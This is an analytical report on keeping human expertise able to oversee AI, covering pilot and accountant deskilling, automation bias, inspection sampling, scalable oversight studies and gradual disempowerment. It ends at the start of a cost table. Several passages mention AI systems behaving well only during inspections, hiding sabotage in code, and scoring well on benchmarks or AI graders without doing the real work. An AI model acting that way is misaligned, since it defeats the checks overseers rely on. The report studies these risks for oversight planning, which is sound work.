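Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator and took the automation away in steps. At one step, the pilots steered by hand but followed the computer's directions. At another, they worked out the directions from their instruments. Finally, they flew with all the automation off.

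The pilots could still read their instruments and control the plane fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with what Casner, speaking to Inside Science, called "flat-out intellectual work", such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

Recognising a failed instrument is the closest of these tasks to overseeing AI, because the pilot has to notice that a normally reliable source is wrong. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these thinking tasks. Mind-wandering may have weakened their thinking skills, or pilots with weaker skills may have found it harder to stay engaged. The study also had only 16 pilots and no earlier test, so it can't show that their skills had declined.

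In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using needles on a display to stay on the correct path. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. This is a reason for a hospital to be cautious about relying on its reviewer's fifteen years of experience.

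Haslbeck and Hörmann conclude that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft, while Casner and colleagues found manual control mostly intact. Both results can be right, because a pilot may fly acceptably and still be less precise than a colleague who has landed by hand more recently. Long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so they would get little landing practice even in a plane without an autopilot. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest, among other remedies, moving crews between long and short routes more often, which would give them more landings without reducing the automation.

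### Accountants after a decade of automation

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied accountants who had left part of their work to an automated accounting system for more than ten years. The system did not involve AI. By the time their employer withdrew it, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

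This is better evidence of lost skill than the Polish study, because the accountants knew the system was gone and had every reason to try. But it comes from only one group, and some of the staff will have changed over ten years. Anyone who joined after the system was introduced may never have learned the tasks.

The difference between the doctors and the accountants is roughly what research on skill decay would predict. The doctors kept doing unaided examinations, while the accountants went a decade without doing the tasks the system had taken over. The hospital's reviewer could end up like either group, depending on how much of the checking the tool leaves to people.

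### Lost skill or automation bias?

A reviewer who approves a wrong dose because the tool raised no alarm may still have the skill to spot the error. Relying on the tool in this way is called automation bias, and experiments can produce it within a single session.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 percent. Radiologists don't lose their skill between one image and the next, so most of that gap must come from deferring to the suggestions.

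Experience helped in this experiment but did not fully protect anyone. Gan and Gan cite a review that found that automation bias affects experts too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

The hospital could find out which problem its reviewer has by planting errors in some of the changes. Suppose it plants 20 while the checking tool is off, and another 20 of similar difficulty that the tool, now on, fails to flag:

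| Reviewer | Errors caught with the tool off | Errors caught with the tool on but silent |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and alert | 17 | 17 |
| Skilled but biased | 17 | 8 |
| Has lost the skill | 8 | 8 |

The numbers are invented, but Gan and Gan propose tests of this kind. The hospital would also need the reviewer's score from a few years earlier, since a reviewer who catches 8 now may never have caught more.

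Few studies come close to measuring the same people's unaided skill before and after years of using AI. The X-ray experiment measures bias well but does not measure how years of using AI affect skill. The two flight simulator studies measured unaided skill, because the computer was off and pilots could not defer to it, but neither had earlier scores for the same pilots. Budzyń and colleagues had earlier results, but they observed doctors in their ordinary work, where a skilled doctor may still not search carefully.

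The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer who has lost the skill needs practice. If the reviewer is biased, the hospital could require them to reach a verdict before seeing the tool's.

### Go players got better

Professional players of the board game Go have improved since machines overtook them. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a program stronger than any human to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often tried moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

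Some of this may be memory, since players can learn a program's usual openings by heart and a program will rate those moves highly.

But Go players also use AI very differently from the accountants, and they still do all the work that made them good players. They aren't allowed to consult it during a tournament game, so every such game is unaided practice with a clear result. Afterwards they can review the game with the program to find their mistakes.

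People can also get better at Go by studying with a superhuman program and still miss its flaws. Professionals had been training with such programs for several years when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues built a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the second program found a way to beat KataGo that human players could learn to copy.

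### What kind of use keeps the skill alive?

Checking AI output can be practice if people have to form a judgement and then find out whether they were right. The customer service agents who still worked faster during software outages had read every suggestion and seen how the customer reacted. Doctors who perform colonoscopies can also find out whether they were right, because a laboratory usually examines the tissue they remove. They can practise recognising adenomas by looking closely at each spot the tool marks, deciding whether it is an adenoma and later reading the laboratory's report.

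The same doctor gets much less practice at searching. If both the doctor and the tool miss an adenoma, nobody tells the doctor unless it causes trouble years later. Similarly, a reviewer who only investigates the tool's warnings may become very good at telling real errors from false alarms, but still get worse at noticing errors the tool doesn't flag, such as a missing dose limit.

Many people seem to drift into less demanding ways of using AI. In a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, office workers said that generative AI had made their tasks feel easier. They were leaving the problem-solving to the system and concentrating on gathering and combining its answers, according to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM. The survey relied on workers' own descriptions of their work and did not test their skills.

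Some skills are not worth this effort. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues who trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. The hospital's reviewer could likewise forget how to write a date field without harming patients, but still needs to be able to recognise a dangerous dose for as long as the hospital relies on a person to catch what the tool misses.

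The evidence favours having the reviewer examine some changes alone and write down a verdict before opening the tool's report. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something close to this for doctors, with regular periods of work or simulation without AI and separate records of how well they do with and without it. No study here has tested whether such a routine preserves skill over several years. It would also slow the reviewer down, and a hospital that bought the tool to save time may not want to lose some of that time.

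## How many competent overseers are enough?

The cost of keeping a country's reviewers in practice depends on how many it needs, and nobody has a good estimate. Some people think a few thousand inspectors would be enough, while others expect checking AI to become one of the main jobs left. A third group expects AI to do most of the checking too. A fourth thinks experts matter less than whether governments and companies still need the public.

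### A small corps of inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed only a couple of resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. They did not say how many people it would employ, but it could be small.

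The best argument for a small corps is that a random sample can reveal a lot about a system. Suppose AI makes a million changes a year to hospital software, and one in a thousand is dangerous. If inspectors examine 3,000 changes at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one dangerous change is:

1 − 0.999^3,000 = 95 percent

Inspecting the sample would take about two full-time workers, at an hour per change. The sample would work just as well if AI made ten million changes. An AI system could not evade it by behaving well only during inspections, as long as it could not tell which changes the inspectors would pick.

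Sampling lets inspectors estimate how often a system fails, but it does not stop most of the failures. The sample would contain about three of the 1,000 dangerous changes, and the other 997 would reach patients unless someone at the hospital caught them. Sampling is also nearly useless against rare disasters. If only one change in a million were dangerous, the sample would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

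Regulators can employ few inspectors partly because the inspectors rely on many competent people at the companies they inspect. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a few dozen staff at the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees whom the agency had authorised to do certification work on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee found in a 2020 report that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the agency's oversight had been inadequate. If AI replaced most of a manufacturer's engineers, a few dozen inspectors would have even fewer competent people to rely on.

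AI also works in many more fields than a reactor inspector has to understand, but a fairly small corps could cover them. If AI worked in 300 specialised fields and each needed 20 inspectors, the corps would have 6,000 members. If they stayed for 30 years, it would have to recruit 200 people a year. Finding them could be difficult, because regulators usually hire people who learned the work elsewhere. As entry-level jobs disappear, the corps would have to train more of its recruits from the beginning.

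A small corps would also hold a lot of power. Its members would decide which AI systems hospitals, banks and courts could use, and few outsiders would know enough to say they were wrong. A government could replace them with loyalists or close the corps, as Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Several separately funded bodies would be harder to capture, but they would compete for the same few experts.

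### When checking becomes the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the economy to need far more checking than people can supply. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the first cost. The second falls much more slowly, because people have limited time, need experience, and may have to wait to see how things turn out. The two costs divide work into four zones:

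| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Correcting a date on a hospital screen is in the safe zone, because anyone can see whether it worked. Redesigning the whole dosing program could be in the risk zone, because an AI system might do it overnight and a reviewer might need months to check it. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, more of its work moves into the risk zone.

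*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to a day to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98 percent of them correctly, at less than three dollars a problem. The researchers already knew the answers. A physicist who didn't, and who checked the AI by solving a problem again, could spend up to a day checking an answer that cost less than three dollars.

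The tasks are also getting longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the mostly software tasks that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a reviewer would need 2.7 hours to check a 27-hour task today. If the trend continued, the tasks AI could do a year from now would take about 27 hours to check.

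A hospital may have financial reasons not to pay for this checking. Suppose a check costs 100 dollars, and each unchecked change has a one in a thousand chance of doing a million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 dollars, so the check is worthwhile for society. But if patients and insurers bear 95 percent of the harm, the hospital expects to lose only 50 dollars by skipping the check, and saves 100. Catalini and colleagues call the risk that such decisions impose on everyone else a "Trojan Horse" externality. They recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm, and public investment in the tools and reliable data that checking requires.

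They also expect the number of people who can check AI's work to fall. Beginners lose the routine work that would have made them experts, and existing experts help to automate themselves, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". For example, an AI company might pay the hospital's reviewer to explain what was wrong with each rejected change, then train its next system on the explanations. The reviewer earns extra money but becomes easier to replace. Refusing would achieve little if a reviewer at another hospital accepted, so each reviewer has a reason to take part even if reviewers as a group lose.

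The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that checking will stay expensive, because AI can also make checking cheaper. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, danluu had AI agents write a compression program from its published specification and ran tests the agents had not seen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, each attempt cost about $3.50 and passed every test about 63 percent of the time. With GPT-6 Astra, each attempt cost about a dollar and passed every test more than 99 percent of the time. The GPT-6 Astra agents also used testing techniques more effectively, but the task had become too easy to show whether this helped.

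No group of agents got a much larger program, a document converter, fully correct, even after an average of about 14 rounds of work. The hidden tests were useful because they did not come from the agents being tested. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can share the blind spots of the systems they check, so their approval can create false confidence. But that warning doesn't include an estimate of how fast the cost of checking will fall, which mostly determines the size of the shortage.

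### Machines that check machines

If AI can do most of the checking, a country may need very few skilled reviewers. AI companies already rely on this to some extent. According to *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), the companies' main strategy for keeping AI safe is to have AI speed up safety research.

Computer-checked proofs show how well this can work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the AI system has to write out every step in a formal language, and a simple program checks that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to understand the proof. Even an AI system far more capable than any mathematician can't get a false step past the checker unless the checker has a bug.

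Someone still has to decide whether the system proved the right thing. An AI system could prove that the hospital's program never rounds a dose by more than half a milligram. The proof would be correct, but the program could still double a half-milligram dose. A person who knows about children's doses would have to notice that the limit should be a percentage.

Experience with verified software suggests that the remaining errors are outside what was proved. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three programs that came with computer-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about things the proofs relied on, such as the specification and the unverified code that connected the program to the rest of the computer. Proofs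 therefore reduce the number of people who need to read code, but make people who can write a good specification more important.

### When there is nothing to prove

Much of what overseers have to judge has no precisely defined correct answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a clear margin. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

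That 60 percent is barely better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60 percent roughly half the time. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

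General ability does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored close to chance on this test.

The human score also calls for caution. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. The 77 percent applies only to pairs chosen because someone saw a clear difference. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the models had used little reasoning and could not search the web. The labels are also opinions, so if a model disagreed with them because it had better judgement, the test would count that as a mistake.

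AI does much better when an experiment can show who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models and experts chose experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best expert attempt using less than half as much computing for its experiments. The margin of error is wide, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as the expert attempt.

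Other tests show a similar split:

- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
- Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers from leading AI agents that had tried to do open-ended AI research.

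A research team at Anthropic therefore had AI agents work on safety problems where fixes are measured by a benchmark rather than judged by a person. The team considers this safer because a person who misjudges a hard task might approve an AI system's errors. However, a system can also learn to score well on the benchmark without fixing the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if two AI systems shared this weakness, one could approve the other's useless work without either detecting the problem.

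### Could experts still judge a system better than they are?

So far, this report has assumed that the hospital reviewer could do the AI system's job, given enough time. If AI becomes much better at the job than any person, even a reviewer who has kept all their skill might be unable to check its work. Losing skill through unemployment would then matter less, because keeping it would not have been enough.

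Checking work can be much easier than doing it. A person who can't solve a difficult sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is right. AI systems can also make their own work easier to judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they were not allowed to read, while two AI systems that had read it argued for different answers. The people chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. But the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A reviewer of AI work would not always have such a reliable source.

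Oversight is more likely to fail when the AI is much more capable than its overseers. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, used games between AI models to estimate how well weaker overseers could control a stronger system. The gap in ability was equivalent to one in chess where the stronger player is expected to take about ten of every eleven points. Even with a chain of increasingly able overseers, the estimated success rate was about 52 percent in a debate game and only about 10 percent when the overseer had to find sabotage hidden in code. Finding hidden sabotage is closer to what the hospital needs. These figures come from a model fitted to simple games, so they are a poor guide to real workplaces, but they suggest that how many overseers are enough depends heavily on the task.

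Adding a person to a better machine can make decisions worse, because the person may overrule the machine when it is right and defer to it when it is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems.

AI has not yet surpassed people at everything. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. As long as AI falls short of people at some work, experienced people can still find faults in that work. They will probably remain useful longest in deciding what a system should do, choosing how to test it and noticing what a test has left out. For example, a mathematician who could never have found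 a proof may still see that it proves the wrong theorem.

### Does control depend on people being needed?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. It also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave, and customers with money to spend. This argument would apply even if every AI system had a competent reviewer.

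If AI did most of this work, these reasons would weaken, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone or tried to seize power. The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that employed hardly anyone might lobby for rules that suited them, and a government that got most of its revenue from those companies would have reason to agree. Laws might still give the hospital's reviewer the right to stop a dangerous change, but nobody powerful would have much reason to enforce them.

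Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments need less tax from ordinary people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the strength of a country's institutions before the money arrives may matter a great deal.

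Kapoor and colleagues also emphasise institutions. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed set mainly by how quickly people and organisations can change, which would leave time to act while governments and companies still depend on people. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform, and they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on well-behaved AI. Their argument addresses the idea that people could lose control quickly, but it is a weaker response to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process that could work through the same institutions.

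Pensioners are a better counterexample, because most of them do no paid work and governments still try hard not to annoy them. In the 2020 American election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. Andrea Louise Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that public pensions helped create this influence. Social Security gave older Americans money, time and a benefit to defend, and they protested in large numbers when politicians threatened to cut it.

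But not everyone without a job has this influence. From 2011 Britain normally raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, but from 2016 to 2020 it froze most working-age benefits. Pensioners vote more than the unemployed, and the public tends to think pensioners have earned their income through past work. Most voters also expect to grow old, while few expect to spend years unemployed.

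If AI displaced most workers, unemployment might become as ordinary as retirement, and the displaced could gain the sympathy that pensioners receive. They would also be a majority. But today's pensions depend on workers' taxes, and pensioners live in countries that still need workers to run the economy and the state. Their example shows that people can keep political power without working, but not that a whole population could. A whole population would have a better chance if people organised and secured a reliable income before their labour lost its value.

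This makes the general skill of voters the most important kind of competence. They would need to recognise when institutions had stopped serving them, and to have independent experts they could trust. A population could have enough of these skills even if few people could review dosing software, but if nobody could, voters would have to rely on the AI companies' own claims about it.

None of the four positions comes with a headcount. The quantities in this table are rough inferences from the arguments:

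| Level of oversight | A small corps is enough | Checking becomes scarce | Machines check machines | Control rests on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and reviewers | Few, with basic skill in using the system and reporting faults | Very many, perhaps millions, with deep task-specific skill | Few, with deep skill in specifying what the system must do | No fixed number, but enough in each field to warn the public |
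| Auditors and regulators | Thousands, with deep skill across many fields | Many, with enough skill to test reviewers as well as systems | Hundreds or thousands, with deep skill in finding flaws that AI checkers share | Enough to work independently of AI companies, with moderate to deep skill |
| Voters | Most adults, with enough general skill to hold the corps to account | Most adults, with enough general skill to support strict liability and public funding | Most adults, with enough general skill to decide what AI should be for | Nearly all adults, with good general skill and the time, income and organisation to use it |

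## Can competence be kept up without an ordinary job?

Nuclear plants and airlines already make their staff practise skills they don't use enough in normal work. The *Licenses* rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, including a full tour of the plant and all the handovers between shifts. The tour and handovers help the operator catch up on any changes to the plant.

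Operators also take a practical test every year. They have to practise some emergencies annually, such as a loss of coolant, and others every two years, such as a failed instrument or a fault in an automatic control system. They can do this on a simulator.

Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. One control-room position staffed around the clock has 273 such shifts in 13 weeks, so in principle it could keep 39 people in practice:

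13 × 7 × 3 / 7 = 39

Staying in practice therefore takes much less than a full-time job. But an operator's licence covers only one plant and expires when the operator's employment there ends, so someone who has been laid off cannot keep the licence by staying in practice.

Airline pilots have to make three take-offs and landings in the same type of plane every 90 days, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule. Anyone who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure. Advanced simulators count. During the pandemic, airlines sent many domestic pilots to do their landings in simulators, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

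### Counting the wrong practice

The pilots' rule counts landings, which are a poor measure of how much a pilot flies by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not determine how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to check the estimate.

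Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in them.

The FAA's tests did not reliably measure manual skill either. A pilot who examines other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most of those he or she tests switch on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of a mistake. Pilots' own accounts were also a poor guide to their skill. In a 2010 study that the audit cites, 80 percent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group scored below the FAA's standard when flying with only basic instruments.

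The FAA's non-binding guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary trips. But pilots may avoid practising. Halldale's trade-press article *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes this partly to fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. A hospital could discourage practice in the same way if it recorded every error its reviewer made while working without the checking tool.

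### Soldiers on a list

The US Army's Individual Ready Reserve consists mostly of former soldiers whom the Army can recall in an emergency. They belong to no unit and usually receive no training. A government that kept a list of laid-off reviewers but gave them no practice would have a similar reserve.

The Army recalled some of these reservists in January 1991, during the Gulf War. Evans (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, followed 241 infantrymen through refresher training and found that most had lost little of their basic skill. But the Army had called up only people who had joined the reserve within the past year. Evans also describes a larger study of the same recall, in which job knowledge faded mostly within six months, and weapons skill faded mostly after ten months.

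*Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) studied volunteer engineers who had been away for seven months to more than ten years. They took a knowledge test, trained for five days and took the test again. How long they had been away had no systematic effect on their first score or on how much they improved.

Their earlier experience mattered more. After the training, 75 percent of those who had served a full tour reached the required standard, compared with 53 percent of those who had only done their initial training. The gap by aptitude was even larger, with 93 percent of those who scored high on the Army's aptitude test reaching the standard, compared with 47 percent of those who scored low.

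These results are encouraging for a reviewer with fifteen years' experience, but the engineers were relearning set procedures. They also took the practical tests immediately after each lesson, so the results don't show how long the recovered skill lasted.

Reservists get feedback from instructors and scored tests, but only once the Army recalls them. Until then they have no real cases to work on. They come back because the law requires it, and most of those recalled in 1991 resented it.

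The Army did little to keep reservists in practice. According to GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve*, most got no training, while a few went on several training tours. The Army had also not measured how fast reservists' skills faded, although the Defense Department had told it to. The training programme cost about 54 million dollars in 1988, or less than 200 dollars per member on GAO's figures.

### Returning doctors and retired programmers

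Doctors in Australia can stay registered without a paid job. The country's medical board requires at least 152 hours of practice a year, or 456 over three years, and counts both unpaid work and work that doesn't involve patients. A doctor could therefore qualify by volunteering at a clinic, which would maintain clinical skill. Sitting on committees could also meet the requirement, but it probably wouldn't maintain that skill.

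Doctors who return after a long break often start under supervision. They treat real patients, and a supervisor tells them what they have missed. Most want their career and salary back, so they rarely lack motivation. The difficulty is finding a hospital that will take them, since a supervisor's time is expensive.

*Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (Elizabeth Grace and colleagues, 2010) reports assessments of 62 American doctors who wanted to return to practice. Those who were older or had been away longer tended to do worse. This differs from the result for the combat engineers, perhaps because medicine changes more while people are away.

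Retired experts are sometimes available at short notice. In March 2020 Britain's medical regulator gave temporary registration to thousands of doctors who had left within the previous three years. Many of the volunteers never got a posting, so a list of willing experts is of limited use unless someone is ready to check, brief and place them.

A month later, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state still used to process unemployment claims. The historian Mar Hicks later argued that the COBOL code had kept working and that newer systems around it had failed. The appeal is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of COBOL programmers caused the trouble.

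Retired programmers can earn good money repairing old systems, and they quickly find out whether a repair has worked. They have real cases to practice on as long as those systems remain in use. If an AI system rewrote a hospital's dosing program, a retired reviewer would still know how dosing errors arise but would no longer know the code.

### Chess players and volunteer programmers

Chess shows how far people can get without being paid. Nearly all players are amateurs. Every game gives them real practice, the result shows how well they played, and a free program can then point out their mistakes. Many enjoy the competition, but those who improve most also study. Neil Charness and colleagues found in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Chess Expertise* (2005) that serious solitary study predicted players' ratings better than the other activities they measured.

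Amateurs have even been good at supervising chess programs. In 2005 two of them, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed computer help, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at analysing a position with several programs and deciding which to trust. Programs have since become so strong that people can add very little.

Open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, is closer to the hospital's work. Volunteers fix programs that people rely on, other programmers review their changes, and users report what breaks. But in a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, about three quarters of contributors had full-time jobs, so the survey offers little evidence of what people would do after years without work. Contributors spent only 2.3 percent of their open-source time on security, which suggests that people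 may be happy to write software without pay but still avoid the duller work of checking it.

The back door discovered in xz Utils in 2024 shows both the weakness and the value of informal checking. This widely used compression program depended on one unpaid, overstretched maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions, gained the right to publish new versions, and hid a back door in them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and tracked down the cause. Nobody had assigned Freund to check xz Utils, but he was a working professional with the skill to investigate.

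### Why a good checker drives out practice

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the better automated checker stopped paying for routine practice. Their model shows why. Reviewers have to tell faulty changes from sound ones, and the model assumes that they wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones. How many faults they catch then depends on how much evidence they have, which comes from three sources:

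total evidence = basic checks + staff skill + automated checker

share of errors caught = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve below it, and 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms. The table shows how these sources produce the detection rates quoted earlier from their illustration, which assume a long period without an outage:

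| | Mediocre checker | Excellent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Staff skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Automated checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Total while the checker works | 7.62 | 16.73 |
| Errors caught while it works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Total when it fails | 5.37 | 0.73 |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

Staff skill is much more valuable alongside the mediocre checker. The formula implies that raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 units increases the share of errors caught from about 53 to 86.8 percent with that checker. With the excellent checker, the same increase raises the share only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. Skill also fades by 15 percent a period in the illustration, so the organisation has to keep paying for training to maintain it, though it pays for only a little with the excellent checker.

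On average this is a reasonable choice. When outages take up a fifth of the time, the organisation with the excellent checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, and the other misses 15.0 percent. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other misses 23.0 percent. Its staff start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods they catch 71.5 percent of errors on their own.

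A hospital may still want a guaranteed minimum catch rate, because a low average does not help a child who receives a wrong dose during an outage. In the illustration, making sure staff could always catch at least half of the errors would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the excellent checker and add nothing for the other. Staff could also be more suspicious during an outage. If they rejected 20 percent of sound changes instead of 5 percent, the least practised team would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent.

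A "period" has no fixed length in the model. The model also assumes that people and the checker provide independent evidence. If both relied on the same wrong dosing table, combining their evidence would overstate how safe the hospital was. In some jobs, a better tool might make expertise more valuable, which would give the employer a reason to keep it. The Polish colonoscopy study can't show whether the model is right.

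### How large a reserve?

Training that starts after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose the hospital needs 1 unit of skill throughout an outage, loses 10 percent each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods have passed. It must cover the first decision and the next three, with three rounds of loss in between:

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

Starting with 1.372 units, it would have 1.235, then 1.111, and finally 1. The general formula is:

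starting skill = skill required / (share kept each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

Becoming an expert reviewer could take ten years. As a hypothetical example, the calculation can use the two yearly losses estimated for Greek teachers:

at 4.3 percent a year: 1 / 0.957⁹ = 1.49

at 17.2 percent a year: 1 / 0.828⁹ = 5.47

The hospital would need to start with about 1.5 times its minimum skill in the first case, and more than five times in the second. These are not forecasts for reviewers, and the 17.2 percent estimate is especially uncertain. If 3 percent of experts also retired each year on top of the 4.3 percent loss, the hospital would need to start with about 1.95 times its minimum, up from 1.49.

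A country needs a smaller reserve of experts if it is already training replacements. If skill can be counted as a number of equally good experts, a country that needs 1,000 reviewers and loses 4.3 percent a year could start with 1,490. Or it could start with 1,000 and have 43 more qualify each year, which would require about 430 people in training at any time. The two options involve similar numbers of people, but the extra 490 experts would cover only one ten-year wait, while training would maintain the number of reviewers for as long as the country kept replacing the trainees.

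### What would practice cost, and who would pay?

Nobody has worked out the full cost of these options for AI oversight, so the table gives rough judgements:

| Option | Cost | Realism | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
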